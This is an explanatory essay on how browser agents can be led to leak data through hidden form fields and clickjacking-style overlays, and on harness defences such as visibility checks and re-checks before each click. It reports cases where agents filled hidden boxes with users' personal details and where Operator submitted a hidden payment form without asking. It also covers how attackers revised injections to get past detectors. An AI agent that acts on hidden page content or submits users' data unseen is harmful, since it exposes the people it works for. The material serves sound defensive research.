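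The wording of the request probably matters too. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) asked eight agents to find the cheapest shoes on a test site where some pages requested personal details. Claude in Chrome didn't give any details in exchange for a discount, and it entered the user's age and zip code only when the page withheld the price until someone did so. The task was to find a price, not to fill in a form, so the agent had a reason to leave the boxes empty. "Fill in this form" seems to cover every box the agent can find, and dos Santos and colleagues attribute their attack's success more to this generality than to the concealment.

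### Anthropic's own tests of hidden fields

Anthropic had tested attacks that used hidden form fields before the Ghost Field study. When it announced the pilot of its extension in August 2025, it reported that prompt injection attacks in 123 test cases succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. A separate "challenge" set covered four kinds of attack specific to browsers, including malicious form fields that are in the DOM but invisible to people, and text placed in a page's address or tab title. The safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to zero.

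The 2025 result of zero seems inconsistent with the 2026 results of 64%, 27% and 19%. Both sets of tests ran without stopping for approval, so that setting doesn't explain the difference. Sample size may explain a little of it. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the challenge set contained (five successes in 14 would give 35.7%), and it didn't report hidden fields separately from the other three kinds of attack.

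The main reason is probably that the tests measured different behaviour. Anthropic presented the hidden fields as a form of prompt injection, and the defences it described look for signs of an attack, such as suspicious patterns of instructions and unusual requests for data. A Ghost Field page contains no instructions beyond the labels on its boxes, and a request for a name and address is normal on a sign-up form. The larger models withheld private keys, which a sign-up form would not normally request.

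Anthropic had also tested one of the same models, Haiku 4.5, against injections in the same extension. In that test, in November 2025, an automated attacker combined injection techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. With improved safeguards, 2.4% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic attributed its progress partly to training the model against injections and partly to classifiers that scan incoming content for them. A few months later, Haiku 4.5 filled in all the hidden boxes in 64% of runs. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, and the extension may have changed in between. But a model can refuse nearly all malicious commands and still fill in a form too completely when its training and classifiers were both aimed at the commands.

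Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the company's pilot-era injection test succeeded against the newer models Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra classifiers. The news site The Decoder reported from Opus 5's system card that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These success rates are much lower than those of 2025, which suggests that hidden instructions have become a much smaller problem for agents built on these models.

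Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Ghost Field experiment on the newer models, so we don't know how often they would fill in the phone box. The extension now also blocks actions that don't match the user's request, which might stop an agent from typing a home address when the user said only "subscribe me with my email". But if the user said "fill in this form", typing the address into the form's address box arguably does match. The Ghost Field pages and data are public, so anyone with access to the newer models could repeat the experiment.

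## What clickjacking showed about hidden controls

Clickjacking tricks people into operating hidden controls too, and browser makers have known about it since 2002. Many defences against it try to allow a click only if the person could see what it would hit, so their record is the closest evidence of how well the visible-only rule works in practice.

*On the fragility and limitations of current Browser-provided Clickjacking protection schemes* (Lekies, Heiderich and colleagues, 2012) divides a typical clickjacking attack into three steps. The attacker's page loads controls from a site where the visitor is already logged in, disguises them, and lures the visitor into clicking on them. In one example, someone plays a kitten game while a transparent copy of their bank's website sits under the cursor, so their next click goes to the bank. The attack works even if the bank's site has no flaw,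 and the bank has trouble telling the click from a deliberate one.

The transparent copy is usually in a frame, a rectangle in which one page displays another. The browser loads the framed page with the visitor's login, so its buttons work.

### From the 2002 warnings to Likejacking

In June 2002, Jesse Ruderman warned in a Mozilla bug report, *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, that a hostile page could frame part of Amazon's site, change how it looked and get visitors to spend money. The developer handling the report replied that transparent frames added no new danger, since a page could already put its own content on top of a frame. Ruderman thought that was a bug too, and suggested making a partly covered frame turn grey and ignore clicks. But many sites had drop-down menus that opened over framed advertisements, and Mozilla closed the report without a fix.

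The developer also remarked that content underneath a frame never receives mouse clicks, and took this as a reason to worry less. Later attacks depended on this behavior. If a fully transparent frame lies over a "claim your free iPad" button, a visitor who tries to click the button clicks the frame instead.

In a second report that year, Ruderman described how a site could make a security dialog appear just as the user was about to click, so that the click approved something the user hadn't read. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues cite the report in *Clickjacking* as an early account of the double-click attack they tested ten years later.

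Two security researchers, Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman, coined the name "clickjacking" in 2008. They had planned to present the attack at a conference that September but withdrew the talk because Adobe wanted time to fix one of its products (Dark Reading, 2008). Grossman told CGISecurity (2008) that they had found the technique about eighteen months earlier and had only recently heard that browser makers had known of it since 2002.

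Criminals and pranksters soon used clickjacking on social networks. In "Likejacking", a page placed an invisible Facebook Like button over something harmless, and each click posted a link to the page for the victim's friends to see. Lekies and colleagues report that Facebook sued one company over such attacks and estimated that the company had been earning about $1.2 million a month.

### Why framing bans don't protect a Like button

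The simplest defence is for a site to refuse to appear in other sites' frames. Early versions used a script that checked for a frame and broke out of it, but attackers found ways to disable it. Microsoft then introduced X-Frame-Options, an instruction that a site sends with a page and the browser enforces. It can forbid framing altogether or allow it only within the same site. A later instruction, frame-ancestors, lets a site list which sites may frame it. Adoption was slow at first. Of the 20,000 popular sites that Lekies and colleagues surveyed in 2012, about 15% had any protection, and most of those relied on scripts.

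A ban on framing suits a bank, which has no reason to appear inside a kitten game. But Facebook designed the Like button to be framed by other people's pages, and a ban would remove it from where it is useful. Facebook could list the permitted sites, but as Huang and colleagues point out, the list would have to include much of the web. A permitted site might also be hostile. In the draft web standard *User Interface Security and the Visibility API*, Kaminsky, Huang and Maone (2016) call the existing bans "all-or-none". The bans control whether a button appears on a page, but the danger for a Like button lies in how it appears.

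Some attacks don't need a frame. Lekies and colleagues describe one that opens the target site in a separate window and brings that window forward between the two clicks of a double-click. They also used Google's image search to get around Google's ban on framing. This worked because browsers at the time compared a framed page only with the outermost page and ignored any frames in between.

### Display, pointer and temporal integrity

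Huang and colleagues proposed protecting the click instead of the frame, so that a click would count only if the person made it in context. They divided this requirement into three guarantees.

Display integrity means that a person can fully see and recognise a control before acting on it. A page breaks it by making the control transparent or by covering any part of it. For example, a hostile page might hide the recipient and the amount in a PayPal payment box but leave the Pay button showing. The button would pass all five of the earlier visibility tests, but the user wouldn't know whom they were paying or how much. A check therefore has to include everything a person needs to read before pressing the button.

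Pointer integrity means users can rely on the cursor to show where their input will go. A page can break it by drawing a false cursor some distance from the real one. It can also fake the blinking cursor in a text box, so that someone believes they are typing into one box when the page has moved keyboard focus to another.

Temporal integrity means that the person has had enough time to take in what they are clicking. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so a button that appears just before the finger comes down gets a click meant for something else. Huang and colleagues compare this to a well-known software bug in which a program checks something, then acts on the result after the thing has changed.

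### How InContext checks a click

The designers of InContext, a browser defence against clickjacking, built a prototype for Internet Explorer 9. They first considered having the browser check a control's style rules, such as its position, size, opacity and stacking order, to work out whether anything covered it. They rejected this because some content could appear on top of a control without following those rules. In 2012 that included Flash content and a kind of pop-up in Internet Explorer. Both have since disappeared, but any style check has the same weakness. It predicts what the screen will look like, and the prediction is wrong whenever something outside the rules draws on the screen.

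They also considered asking each site to supply a picture of its control for the browser to compare with the screen. But browsers draw the same button slightly differently, and a fixed picture can't include a payment amount that changes with each order.

InContext makes its own reference picture at the moment of the click:

1. The site that owns a control marks it as sensitive.
2. When someone clicks on the control, the browser gets a screenshot from the operating system and crops it to the rectangle that the control occupies.
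3. The browser draws the control alone on a blank surface.
4. It compares the two pictures.
5. If they match, the browser delivers the click. If they differ, it cancels the click and notifies the site.

The browser's layout engine supplies only the control's position and size, which are much easier to get right than a full account of what covers what. Because the screenshot comes from the operating system, it also shows windows belonging to other programs. InContext disallows transparency within the control, since otherwise a decoy could show through, and ignores any zoom or rotation that the surrounding page applies to it.

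A further condition deals with timing. The browser cancels the click unless the control has been fully visible and still for a minimum period.

The picture check added about 12 milliseconds to a click on the Like button and 31 to a click in PayPal's checkout box, the largest control tested. Taking the screenshot accounted for most of the delay. People are unlikely to notice either delay.

An earlier tool called ClearClick, part of the NoScript extension for Firefox, also compared pictures. It checked every frame from another site, raised false alarms on some of them, and asked the user to confirm the click. InContext avoids the false alarms by checking only controls that a site has marked. Andrews (2012) objected on a W3C mailing list that sites shouldn't choose which controls to protect, because users might want protection for others. He also pointed out that browser extensions and personal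 settings legitimately change what people see. If a user's extension draws a warning over a payment button, the two pictures differ and the button stops working.

### How often the attacks worked

In February 2012, Huang and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents for an interactive task lasting about a minute. They randomly assigned each person to one of 27 groups, which differed in the simulated attack and defence.

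The researchers recruited 3,521 people. They excluded 370 who had taken part before and another 1,087, in groups that used a Facebook Like button, who couldn't be confirmed as logged in to Facebook. That left the 2,064 given in the paper's abstract. The second group made up more than half of the participants in one of the three experiments. Excluding them shouldn't distort the comparison between defences, since being logged in doesn't depend on which defence someone gets, but the results of that experiment describe only people who were logged in.

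One attack used a false cursor. A loud video advertisement played next to a "skip this ad" link, and a click that seemed to land on the link instead gave the site access to the person's webcam. The attack worked on 43% of participants. On a version of the page without the attack, about half the people tried to skip the advertisement. If the same share tried to skip it during the attack, it worked on about 84% of them.

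Another attack asked people to double-click a button and opened a Google permission window after the first click. The second click gave the attacker access to their email, and the attack worked on 47% of them. Google had blocked its permission page from appearing in frames, but that didn't stop the attack, which used a separate window. Many of the people who escaped did so only because the window loaded slowly.

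| Attack | Defence | People caught |
|---|---|---|
| False cursor | none | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| | no custom cursors | 12 of 72 (16%) |
| | screen freezes when the real cursor reaches the dialog | 11 of 70 (15%) |
| | screen freezes 10 pixels before | 9 of 72 (12%) |
| | screen freezes 20 pixels before | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| | the same, with sound muted | 2 of 70 (2%) |
| | the same, with the surroundings darkened | 2 of 71 (2%) |
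| | the same, with both | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Double click | none | 43 of 90 (47%) |
| | button inactive for 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| | button inactive for 500 milliseconds | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| | cursor must leave the window and come back | 0 of 88 |

The percentages are rounded down, as in the paper. Even with no attack, 4 of 68 people gave access to the webcam, so freezing the screen 20 pixels early brought the false-cursor attack's success rate down to roughly that baseline.

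The highest figure, 98%, came from a whack-a-mole game with a $100 prize, in which players clicked on buttons as fast as they could until a Like button replaced one of them. This figure is weak evidence about clickjacking, because in another version of the game the Like button appeared undisguised as the next target and 83 of 84 people clicked on it, the same number as with the false cursor and the timing trick.

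Huang and colleagues therefore also counted a stricter outcome, in which the person clicked the Like button the first time the cursor reached it. This excludes people who hovered around the button before deciding to press it. The "combined" defence in the following table froze the screen, kept the button inactive for half a second after it appeared, and required the cursor to leave and come back.

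| Defence | Clicked on the cursor's first visit | Clicked at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 of 84 (92%) | 83 (98%) |
| Combined, no margin around the button | 42 of 77 (54%) | 76 (98%) |
| Combined, 10-pixel margin | 27 of 78 (34%) | 67 (85%) |
| Combined, 20-pixel margin | 12 of 73 (16%) | 51 (69%) |
| The same, surroundings darkened | 10 of 73 (13%) | 52 (71%) |
| 20-pixel margin, 250 ms wait after the cursor arrives | 6 of 77 (7%) | 46 (59%) |
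| 20-pixel margin, 500 ms wait | 3 of 73 (4%) | 45 (61%) |
| 20-pixel margin, 500 ms wait, surroundings darkened | 6 of 73 (8%) | 54 (73%) |
| 20-pixel margin, 1,000 ms wait | 1 of 71 (1%) | 45 (63%) |
| No margin, 500 ms wait | 16 of 77 (20%) | 71 (92%) |

The defences nearly eliminated clicks that people made before they could react. But even with a one-second wait, 45 of 71 players still pressed a button that they had time to see. Some later told the researchers that they hadn't clicked it, although the logs showed them moving the mouse around it for several seconds before they did.

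The picture comparison is the part of InContext that most resembles a visible-only rule, but none of the 27 groups tested it. All the defences in the tables concern the pointer or the timing, and the researchers simulated them. The technical case for the comparison is that, if it works as designed, a click can't reach a marked control that looks different from its reference picture. How much this protects people in practice has not been measured.

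### Intersection Observer v2

Later work moved away from comparing pixels. Kaminsky and colleagues (two of whom, Huang and Maone, had worked on InContext and ClearClick) explain that a browser hands its drawing instructions to a graphics chip and that reading the finished picture back is slow. Under their draft, the browser would draw a protected frame on top of everything else. It could also reject a click unless the frame had stayed unchanged for a set time, 800 milliseconds by default.

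A related feature called Intersection Observer v2 is in use today. The original Intersection Observer lets a script detect when an element scrolls into the window, but not whether something covers it. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*, a guide for developers, explains that the second version adds a value called "isVisible". The browser sets it to true only when it can guarantee that no other page content covers the element and no visual effect alters it, so an element may still be visible when the value is false.

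The standard lets a browser report a visible element as not visible, but never a hidden element as visible. The browser can therefore use quick approximations, such as treating a rounded button as a rectangle. An element counts as not visible if it has any opacity below 100%, any filter, however faint, or any rotation. A button at 99% opacity therefore fails, although nobody could tell it from a solid one. This rule avoids having to choose the opacity threshold that Mozilla's developers argued over, because an attacker gains nothing by raising an element's opacity from 0 to 0.01.

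The feature's main purpose is to stop fraud with framed advertisements, where a publisher places an invisible advertisement over a video that people want to click. In web.dev's example, the advertiser counts a click only if the whole advertisement has been visible for at least 800 milliseconds. Mistakenly reporting "not visible" costs the publisher a small payment, while mistakenly reporting "visible" means paying a cheat, so it makes sense to lean towards "not visible".

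Other uses call for a test that errs towards "visible". vmpstr (2022) wrote that a different visibility test proposed for browsers would allow false positives but not false negatives. The checkVisibility function described earlier also leans towards "visible", since it accepts a button at 1% opacity. A harness that used it to decide what an agent may press could let the agent press buttons the user can't see.

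Intersection Observer v2 can guarantee that no other page content covers an element, but it doesn't account for windows from other programs, which InContext's screenshots would show. It also doesn't check whether text stands out from its background. According to Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking*, Chrome has had the feature since April 2019 and Edge since January 2020, while Firefox and Safari lack it. MDN's *IntersectionObserver* still labels it experimental.

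### Password managers in 2025

In August 2025, the security researcher Marek Tóth showed that clickjacking still worked against password managers. He tested the browser extensions of 11 password managers and found all of them vulnerable, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. These extensions add a small prompt to the page, offering to fill in a login or a card number. A hostile page could make that prompt invisible and put it where the visitor would click to dismiss a cookie notice, and that one click could release card details or personal data.

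Stealing logins was harder because the extensions fill them in only on the site they belong to. But they also filled them in on all of that site's subdomains, so an attacker who found a flaw anywhere on the site could use it to steal them. One click then exposed the stored username and password in 10 of the 11 extensions and a one-time login code in 9. In some scenarios, 8 were open to attacks on passkeys, which are meant to replace passwords. Six vendors had released no fix when the findings came out, although Bitwarden released one soon afterwards. USC Office of Cybersecurity's *Clickjacking password manager exploit* (2025) noted on 27 August that nobody had reported a real attack.

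Framing bans don't help here, because the extension puts its prompt directly into the page structure, where the page's own scripts can restyle it. *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025), an advisory from CERT/CC, a US security coordination centre, concluded that no website, vendor or user could eliminate the problem alone.

In Fu and Wang's tests, Bitwarden was good at recognising address and card fields that a page had hidden, but Tóth's attack worked on it because the page hid Bitwarden's own prompt. An agent that runs as a browser extension could have the same weakness if it draws an Approve button inside the page, because the page can hide the button under something else. The agent's own controls therefore belong in a browser panel that the page can't touch.

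### When an agent clicks and a person watches

In clickjacking, the same person looks at the screen and clicks, and the attack tricks them into clicking something other than what they see. With an agent, the software clicks and the person only watches, so different defences are useful.

A clickjacker has to put a hidden button where the visitor is about to click, which takes a decoy and good timing. An agent that works from the page's structure can fill in the newsletter form's hidden phone number field without being tricked into it.

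The two cases also differ in who hides the control. In clickjacking, Facebook or the bank wants people to see its control, and another site conceals it. InContext depends on that honest owner to mark the control as sensitive. On the newsletter form, the site that hid the phone box wants the number, so it has no reason to mark the box. Comparing what's on screen with a reference picture of the box drawn alone doesn't help much either. If the page has made its own box transparent, the box is blank in the reference picture too, and on a blank background the two pictures match.

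A harness could instead draw the page with and without the control, and refuse to use the control if the two pictures were the same. This needs no help from the site and would catch the phone box, the address box and most of the hidden fields in the Ghost Field study, but it brings back the threshold problem.

Speed matters less for agents than it did for browsers. Kaminsky and colleagues rejected pixel comparison because reading the screen back was too slow, but a screenshot agent already reads the screen at every step, and an extra 31 milliseconds is tiny compared with the time a model takes to choose an action. So the harness can check every control the agent uses, whether or not the site has marked it. Andrews's objection still applies, though, because a password manager's icon inside a text box could set off a false alarm.

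An agent can also treat a control as not visible when in doubt, but it fails at its task if it wrongly rejects the Subscribe button, whereas an advertiser loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting a click. Intersection Observer v2 would also report the transparent inputs behind styled checkboxes and upload buttons as not visible, so the agent would have to click the styled control or hand the step to the user.

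The delays need the most rethinking. Half a second was enough to stop a click that was already on its way when the screen changed. An agent's decision may be several seconds old when the click happens, and a button that appeared two seconds ago would pass a half-second test even though the agent has never seen it. The harness should instead check that the control and its surroundings haven't changed since the observation on which the model based its choice. People need a delay because they are slow to notice changes, but software can make the comparison at the moment of the click. (Researchers have since measured this gap in agents.)

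The person watching still needs far more than half a second to look at the right place, understand what the agent is about to do and reach the stop button. The participants in the 2012 experiments were at least looking at the part of the screen where they thought they were clicking, while a watcher may be looking somewhere else.

Most of the pointer defences protect human hands and eyes. An agent that clicks by coordinates or by reference number doesn't follow a cursor, but a user watching it might. If the agent's software shows a moving cursor so that people can keep track, a page could draw a second, fake one. A page can also affect the agent directly by moving the typing position between two keystrokes, so the harness should confirm which box is active before it types. Darkening everything except the control in use might help a watcher find the right spot. Huang and colleagues found that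 it had no measurable benefit beyond that of freezing the screen, but their participants were doing the clicking themselves.

A bank can protect its site from clickjacking by refusing to let other pages load it in a frame. An attacker then can't lay the site invisibly over a kitten game to capture the player's clicks, whether the player is a person or an agent.

### Agents misled by overlays

An agent can also be the victim of ordinary clickjacking. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that works from screenshots. They built a blog page with an "Enter the blog" button lined up with another site's hidden form for making a simulated payment. They asked the agent to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only button it could see and, without asking for confirmation,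 submitted the payment form in the user's logged-in session.

A person would probably have clicked the button too. A user watching the agent would have seen it press the button they had asked it to press, and would have seen no reason to step in. A screenshot agent sees only what is on the screen, but its click goes to whatever the browser has at that position, which may be something different.

Jones and colleagues at Microsoft attribute the failure partly to timing, since the agent plans from a still picture and the page may change before it acts. That is a real weakness, but the page they describe need not have changed. If the hidden form was there from the start, a fresh screenshot just before the click would have looked the same as the old one. The missing protection was display integrity. To check it, the harness must find out which element will receive the click and whether that element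 is the one on display.

The researchers describe this as a single demonstration and give no success rate. They write that similar attacks worked on several other agents inside Microsoft, and that OpenAI has since added protections to Operator. Newer models may well be more cautious about such a page, but caution helps little when the image they see contains nothing suspicious.

Page-structure agents could do better on this test, depending on how their harness clicks. If the harness sends the click straight to the "Enter the blog" element, the payment form never receives it. If the harness instead clicks on the screen at the element's midpoint, the form gets the click, just as it would from a screenshot agent. The direct method is safer against overlays, but it also lets an agent operate a phone box thousands of pixels off screen. A harness can avoid both problems by clicking at a position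 on the screen, as a person would, after confirming that the element the agent chose is visible there and will receive the click.

Confirming this is harder when the control is in another site's frame. As web.dev explains, a script on the outer page can't determine whether something covers an element inside such a frame. An agent built into the browser, or controlling it from outside, can have wider access than a page's scripts, so it is better able to check. For payments and account changes, Jones and colleagues would also require the user to log in again, however confident the agent is about the button.

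## Ways to confine an agent to the visible page

A developer can apply a visible-only rule at several points. The harness can limit what the model reads, check each action before it reaches the page, or inspect the data just before the browser sends it. Each method stops some violations that the others miss, and most of them can run together.

### Screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard

The simplest design is a screenshot agent, which acts only through mouse positions and the keyboard. Nobody has to define "visible", because the model never receives a list of elements. The agent can't click the newsletter form's hidden phone box, but it might still reach it by pressing Tab, which is another reason for the harness to confirm which box is active before the agent types.

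The main drawback of using screenshots is that the agent needs extra steps. Lù, Kamath and colleagues point out in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) that a screenshot doesn't show the contents of a collapsed menu, so the agent has to open the menu to see them. But screenshots are cheap to process. Lù and colleagues estimate that a full page structure can exceed a million tokens, which would have made a 20-step task with GPT-4.1 cost about $40. That is an extreme case, since many agents that read page structure use a condensed version.

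Screenshots don't protect an agent from malicious content that is in plain view. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups over pictures of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked routine, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Its button either downloaded a file or led to a sign-in or permission page that the attacker controlled. The button's destination was in the page's HTML but wasn't shown on the screen.

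With no defence, the screenshot agent did what the attacker wanted in 92.0% of 540 runs. An agent that also received a list of the page's controls did so in 89.3%, so restricting the agent to the screen gave no advantage. The researchers then tested ten defences on the screenshot agent, against an attacker who knew how each one worked and could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. The attacks succeeded in 91.87% of runs on average. Against one detector, SnapGuard, the original pop-ups had succeeded 24.3% of the time, but the revised ones succeeded 78.3% of the time.

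These rates probably overstate the danger to commercial agents. The main agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and the website behind each pop-up was only a picture, so the agent couldn't dismiss the pop-up and continue its task. But the comparison between the two kinds of agent doesn't depend on either limitation.

An agent that works from screenshots gets less information than a person would. A person can usually rest the mouse on a link and read its address in the corner of the browser window. A harness could give the agent the same address before each click without breaking the visible-only rule, because the user can see it too.

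### Removing hidden content before the model reads it

An agent that reads a page's structure needs a filter to keep out hidden content, which a screenshot leaves out automatically. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) presents one, a browser extension based on the principle that an agent shouldn't reason over anything its user can't perceive. The extension checks the style of the element containing each piece of text. It blocks the page if the element's opacity is below 0.1, its font size is close to zero, or it lies outside the window, with exceptions for accessibility labels and content further down the page. A larger model then checks the remaining text for manipulation, and a final guard checks where each request is going and whether it would change anything there.

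Lan and Kaul tested the system on 1,000 samples, of which about 240 were attacks that used hidden content. The filter blocked 89 attacks, taking about 0.06 milliseconds each. Even if all 89 used hidden content, the filter caught only 37% of the attacks it was meant for. One likely reason is that some samples placed text behind other elements, which the published rules don't check for. The later stages caught most of the rest, and six attacks got through the whole system.

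In a second test, attackers who knew the design made 300 attempts, and the filter stopped none of them. They split their instructions into single characters, worded them politely, or sent data to permitted sites, and a visibility check isn't designed to stop any of these methods. The later stages stopped all but two attempts. The system also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, all because of the final guard's rigid list of permitted sites.

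This design would help little with the newsletter form. The filter examines text, so it would probably miss an empty phone number box unless the site had hidden a written label with it. The final guard would presumably also let the form through, because signing up means sending data to that site. A filter for a visible-only agent therefore has to remove hidden controls as well as hidden text.

A filter for hidden content should remove only the hidden parts of a page. Lan and Kaul's extension rejects the whole page, which makes sense if the page is an attack, but many legitimate sites contain invisible content. Even careful filtering removes some information that is useful to the agent, such as the off-screen word "Search" that explains a magnifying-glass icon.

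### Two rules for the newsletter form

Filtering removes hidden controls from the model's input, but it can miss some, and others can become hidden after the model has read the page. The harness can therefore check again when the agent acts. It looks up the element the agent has chosen, tests whether the user can see it, and blocks the action if not.

This check has to cover every way of changing a field, including typing, choosing from a menu and setting a value directly. It can't cover JavaScript that the agent runs on the page, because a script can write to any field without going through the harness. To enforce the rule, a developer has to prevent the agent from running its own scripts.

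The wording of the rule matters a great deal. Suppose the user gives the agent an email address, a phone number and a postal address, and asks it to fill in the newsletter form. The developer might choose the rule "submit nothing hidden" or "the agent writes nothing hidden".

| Part of the form | "Submit nothing hidden" | "The agent writes nothing hidden" |
|---|---|---|
| Email box | the site receives the address | the site receives the address |
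| Phone box, off screen | the site receives nothing | the site receives an empty box |
| Address box, "display: none" | the site receives nothing | the site receives an empty box |
| Security token, hidden input | the site receives no token and rejects the form | the site receives the token and accepts the form |

The first rule protects the phone number and the address, but it also removes the security token, so the user doesn't get the newsletter. Exempting every input of type "hidden" would let the token through, but it would also give the site an obvious place to put a phone number field.

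Under the second rule, the harness stops the agent from typing in the phone and address boxes but does not change the token. When the agent presses Subscribe, the browser sends the same data it would send for a person.

The second rule has drawbacks too. It can block a legitimate control when the visibility test is wrong, as it may be with the transparent inputs behind styled checkboxes. It is unclear how often this would happen to agents. The closest evidence is Lin and colleagues' autofill study, in which the software rarely flagged a visible field by mistake.

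### What the second rule misses

The second rule covers only what the agent writes. A page's own scripts can also write to hidden fields, even when the agent follows the rule. When the agent types an email address into the visible box, a script might copy it into a hidden field that goes to an advertiser. A script could also add data that nobody typed, such as the page the user came from or an estimate of their location. The site might also have filled in a hidden field from the start, for example with "yes" for marketing calls.

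People who fill in forms by hand face the same problems, so it may be unfair to expect a visible-only rule to solve them. But an agent can make these problems worse by visiting more sites than its user would and judging those sites less carefully.

Browser autofill is a more serious gap because it can release data the agent never had. If the agent clicks the email box and accepts a stored profile, the browser may fill in the phone and address boxes as well. Shapira and colleagues showed an agent called Do Browser exposing a Facebook login through autofill. Ukani and colleagues found 30 vulnerabilities in eight browser agents, including cases where sensitive personal information was "autocompleted" into form fields. The harness should either switch autofill off while the agent is working or treat autofilled text as something the agent wrote and check every field autofill touches.

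The rule also can't stop an agent from revealing information about the user by choosing a visible option. The agents in *AgentTell* revealed the user's union membership this way.

### Comparing the form with the screen before sending it

Dos Santos and colleagues propose a check before submission, which could catch some of what page scripts do. But if it flagged every field missing from the rendered page, it would always flag the newsletter's security token, and also the honeypots and leftover fields on ordinary sites.

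A better version would compare each hidden value with its value when the page loaded. The harness would ignore the token, which hasn't changed. If the phone box was empty and now contains a number, the harness would hold the form. If a hidden field now contains the email address, the harness could match it to the visible box and allow it, since the user meant to give the site that address. The harness would flag an estimate of the user's location, because it matches nothing on the screen.

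The check would still raise false alarms on some legitimate sites, such as those that fetch their token after the page has loaded or use a script to record how long the visitor took to fill in the form. A malicious site could evade the check by scrambling the data so that it no longer looks like a phone number, or by storing the data in the hidden field before the harness takes its first reading.

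The greater weakness of a check at submission is that a site can capture what the agent types before the form is submitted, as the Environmental Injection Attack showed. Lan and Kaul's guard intercepts two of the functions that page scripts use to send data, but a page can also leak information by loading an image whose address contains it. A check at submission should therefore supplement the check on each write, not replace it, because the check on each write can stop the agent from typing the phone number into the page at all.

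### When the page changes before the agent acts

These checks describe the page at one moment, and the agent may act several seconds later. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases where the page changed during that gap, nine on pages built for the experiment and five on real websites. In some cases, an advertisement or pop-up covered the control or pushed it aside. In others, the control stayed in place but the information on the page changed. For example, the user had set a $600 limit for a ticket, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding.

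The seven agents that clicked by screen position failed in all 14 cases. The three that acted on elements directly failed in nine, but they handled all five cases where a control had moved or been covered, because the action went to the element they had chosen. For these changes, how an agent acts matters more than what it reads: Midscene, one of the seven, read the page structure but still failed because it clicked by position.

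Jiang and colleagues then added a re-check to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI:

1. When the agent observes the page, a monitor starts recording changes to the page's elements, text and main attributes, and to the size of visible elements.
2. The model chooses an action while the monitor keeps recording.
3. Just before the action, the harness reads the record.
4. If nothing has changed, the agent acts. If something has, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

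Before this change, the agent failed in every case. Afterwards, it didn't fail once in ten runs of each case. Telling the model to watch for page updates had no measurable effect.

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) studied agents that operate a whole desktop from screenshots. Over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from about 3 to 13 seconds. Xu's re-check takes a second screenshot just before the click, compares it with the first both around the target and across the rest of the screen, and checks for suspicious new windows.

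| | Jiang and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| What the re-check compares | page structure, text and element sizes | screenshots and the list of open windows |
| Changes it stopped | all 14 test cases | 180 of 180 visible overlays and 1 of 45 invisible ones |
| Added delay per action | under 0.05 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |

The invisible overlays were transparent layers that appeared over a web page after the first screenshot and captured the agent's click. The two screenshots looked the same, so the comparison had no difference to detect. The single success was an accident caused by an unrelated browser animation. Xu's attacker was already running software on the user's computer, which is harder to arrange than a malicious website, but a website can put a transparent layer over its own buttons without that access.

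Monitoring the page structure might catch a layer like this. But the attributes Jiang and colleagues list for their monitor don't include an element's style, and a page could activate an existing layer by changing a style. Confirming which element will receive the click, the safeguard suggested earlier for overlays, is more direct.

False alarms are the main practical concern with both methods. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts of a page can cause unnecessary pauses. Their test also counts a cancelled action as a success, although the user still doesn't have the ticket. Xu reports no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent, and little else was changing on the desktop. Xu's method stops the agent if changes away from the target cover more than 0.2% of the screen. On the test screen that is about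 64 pixels square, which is smaller than most animated advertisements.

A less disruptive approach would have the agent look at the page again and choose a new action, involving the user only if the page kept changing. The harness could also ignore changes that don't affect the chosen control or the facts behind the decision, such as the price, but it would need a way to identify those facts.

Neither re-check fully closes the gap. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, during which the page can still change. They suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a condition, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would perform the action only if the condition still held, so the page would have no time to change between the two.

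### Access control gadgets

Some data is sensitive enough that users may want to release it themselves. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed access control gadgets, which let people grant permissions without reading a prompt. A gadget is a button or text box that appears inside an app but belongs to the operating system. Pressing a camera gadget, for example, lets the app take one picture.

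The system protects both the gadget's appearance and the user's input. An app can't draw on a gadget or cover it unnoticed, because the system greys out and disables any gadget that is even partly obscured. A gadget works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. The press must come from a physical device, such as a mouse or touchscreen, because one program can't generate input for another.

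Roesner and colleagues built a gadget for the data that browsers autofill. It is a text box for one type of data, such as a surname or a credit card number, and the app receives the contents only when the user has finished with the box and moved on. If the newsletter form used one for its phone number, the gadget would be off screen and therefore inactive, so the site would never receive the stored number.

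The researchers also reviewed published security flaws in Chrome and Firefox that involved access to users' data and devices. By their own analysis, the design would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. They then examined 100 popular Android apps and concluded that only five needed permanent access to resources such as the user's text messages. The others could have relied on gadgets or on access the user had scheduled.

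Those apps already had a person pressing their buttons, but people use agents to avoid doing that. Under this design an agent's click wouldn't count, so the agent would have to stop at every gadget and wait for its user. This strongly guarantees that someone was present, but it would be tedious for every box on a form. It makes more sense for credit card numbers, passwords and the camera.

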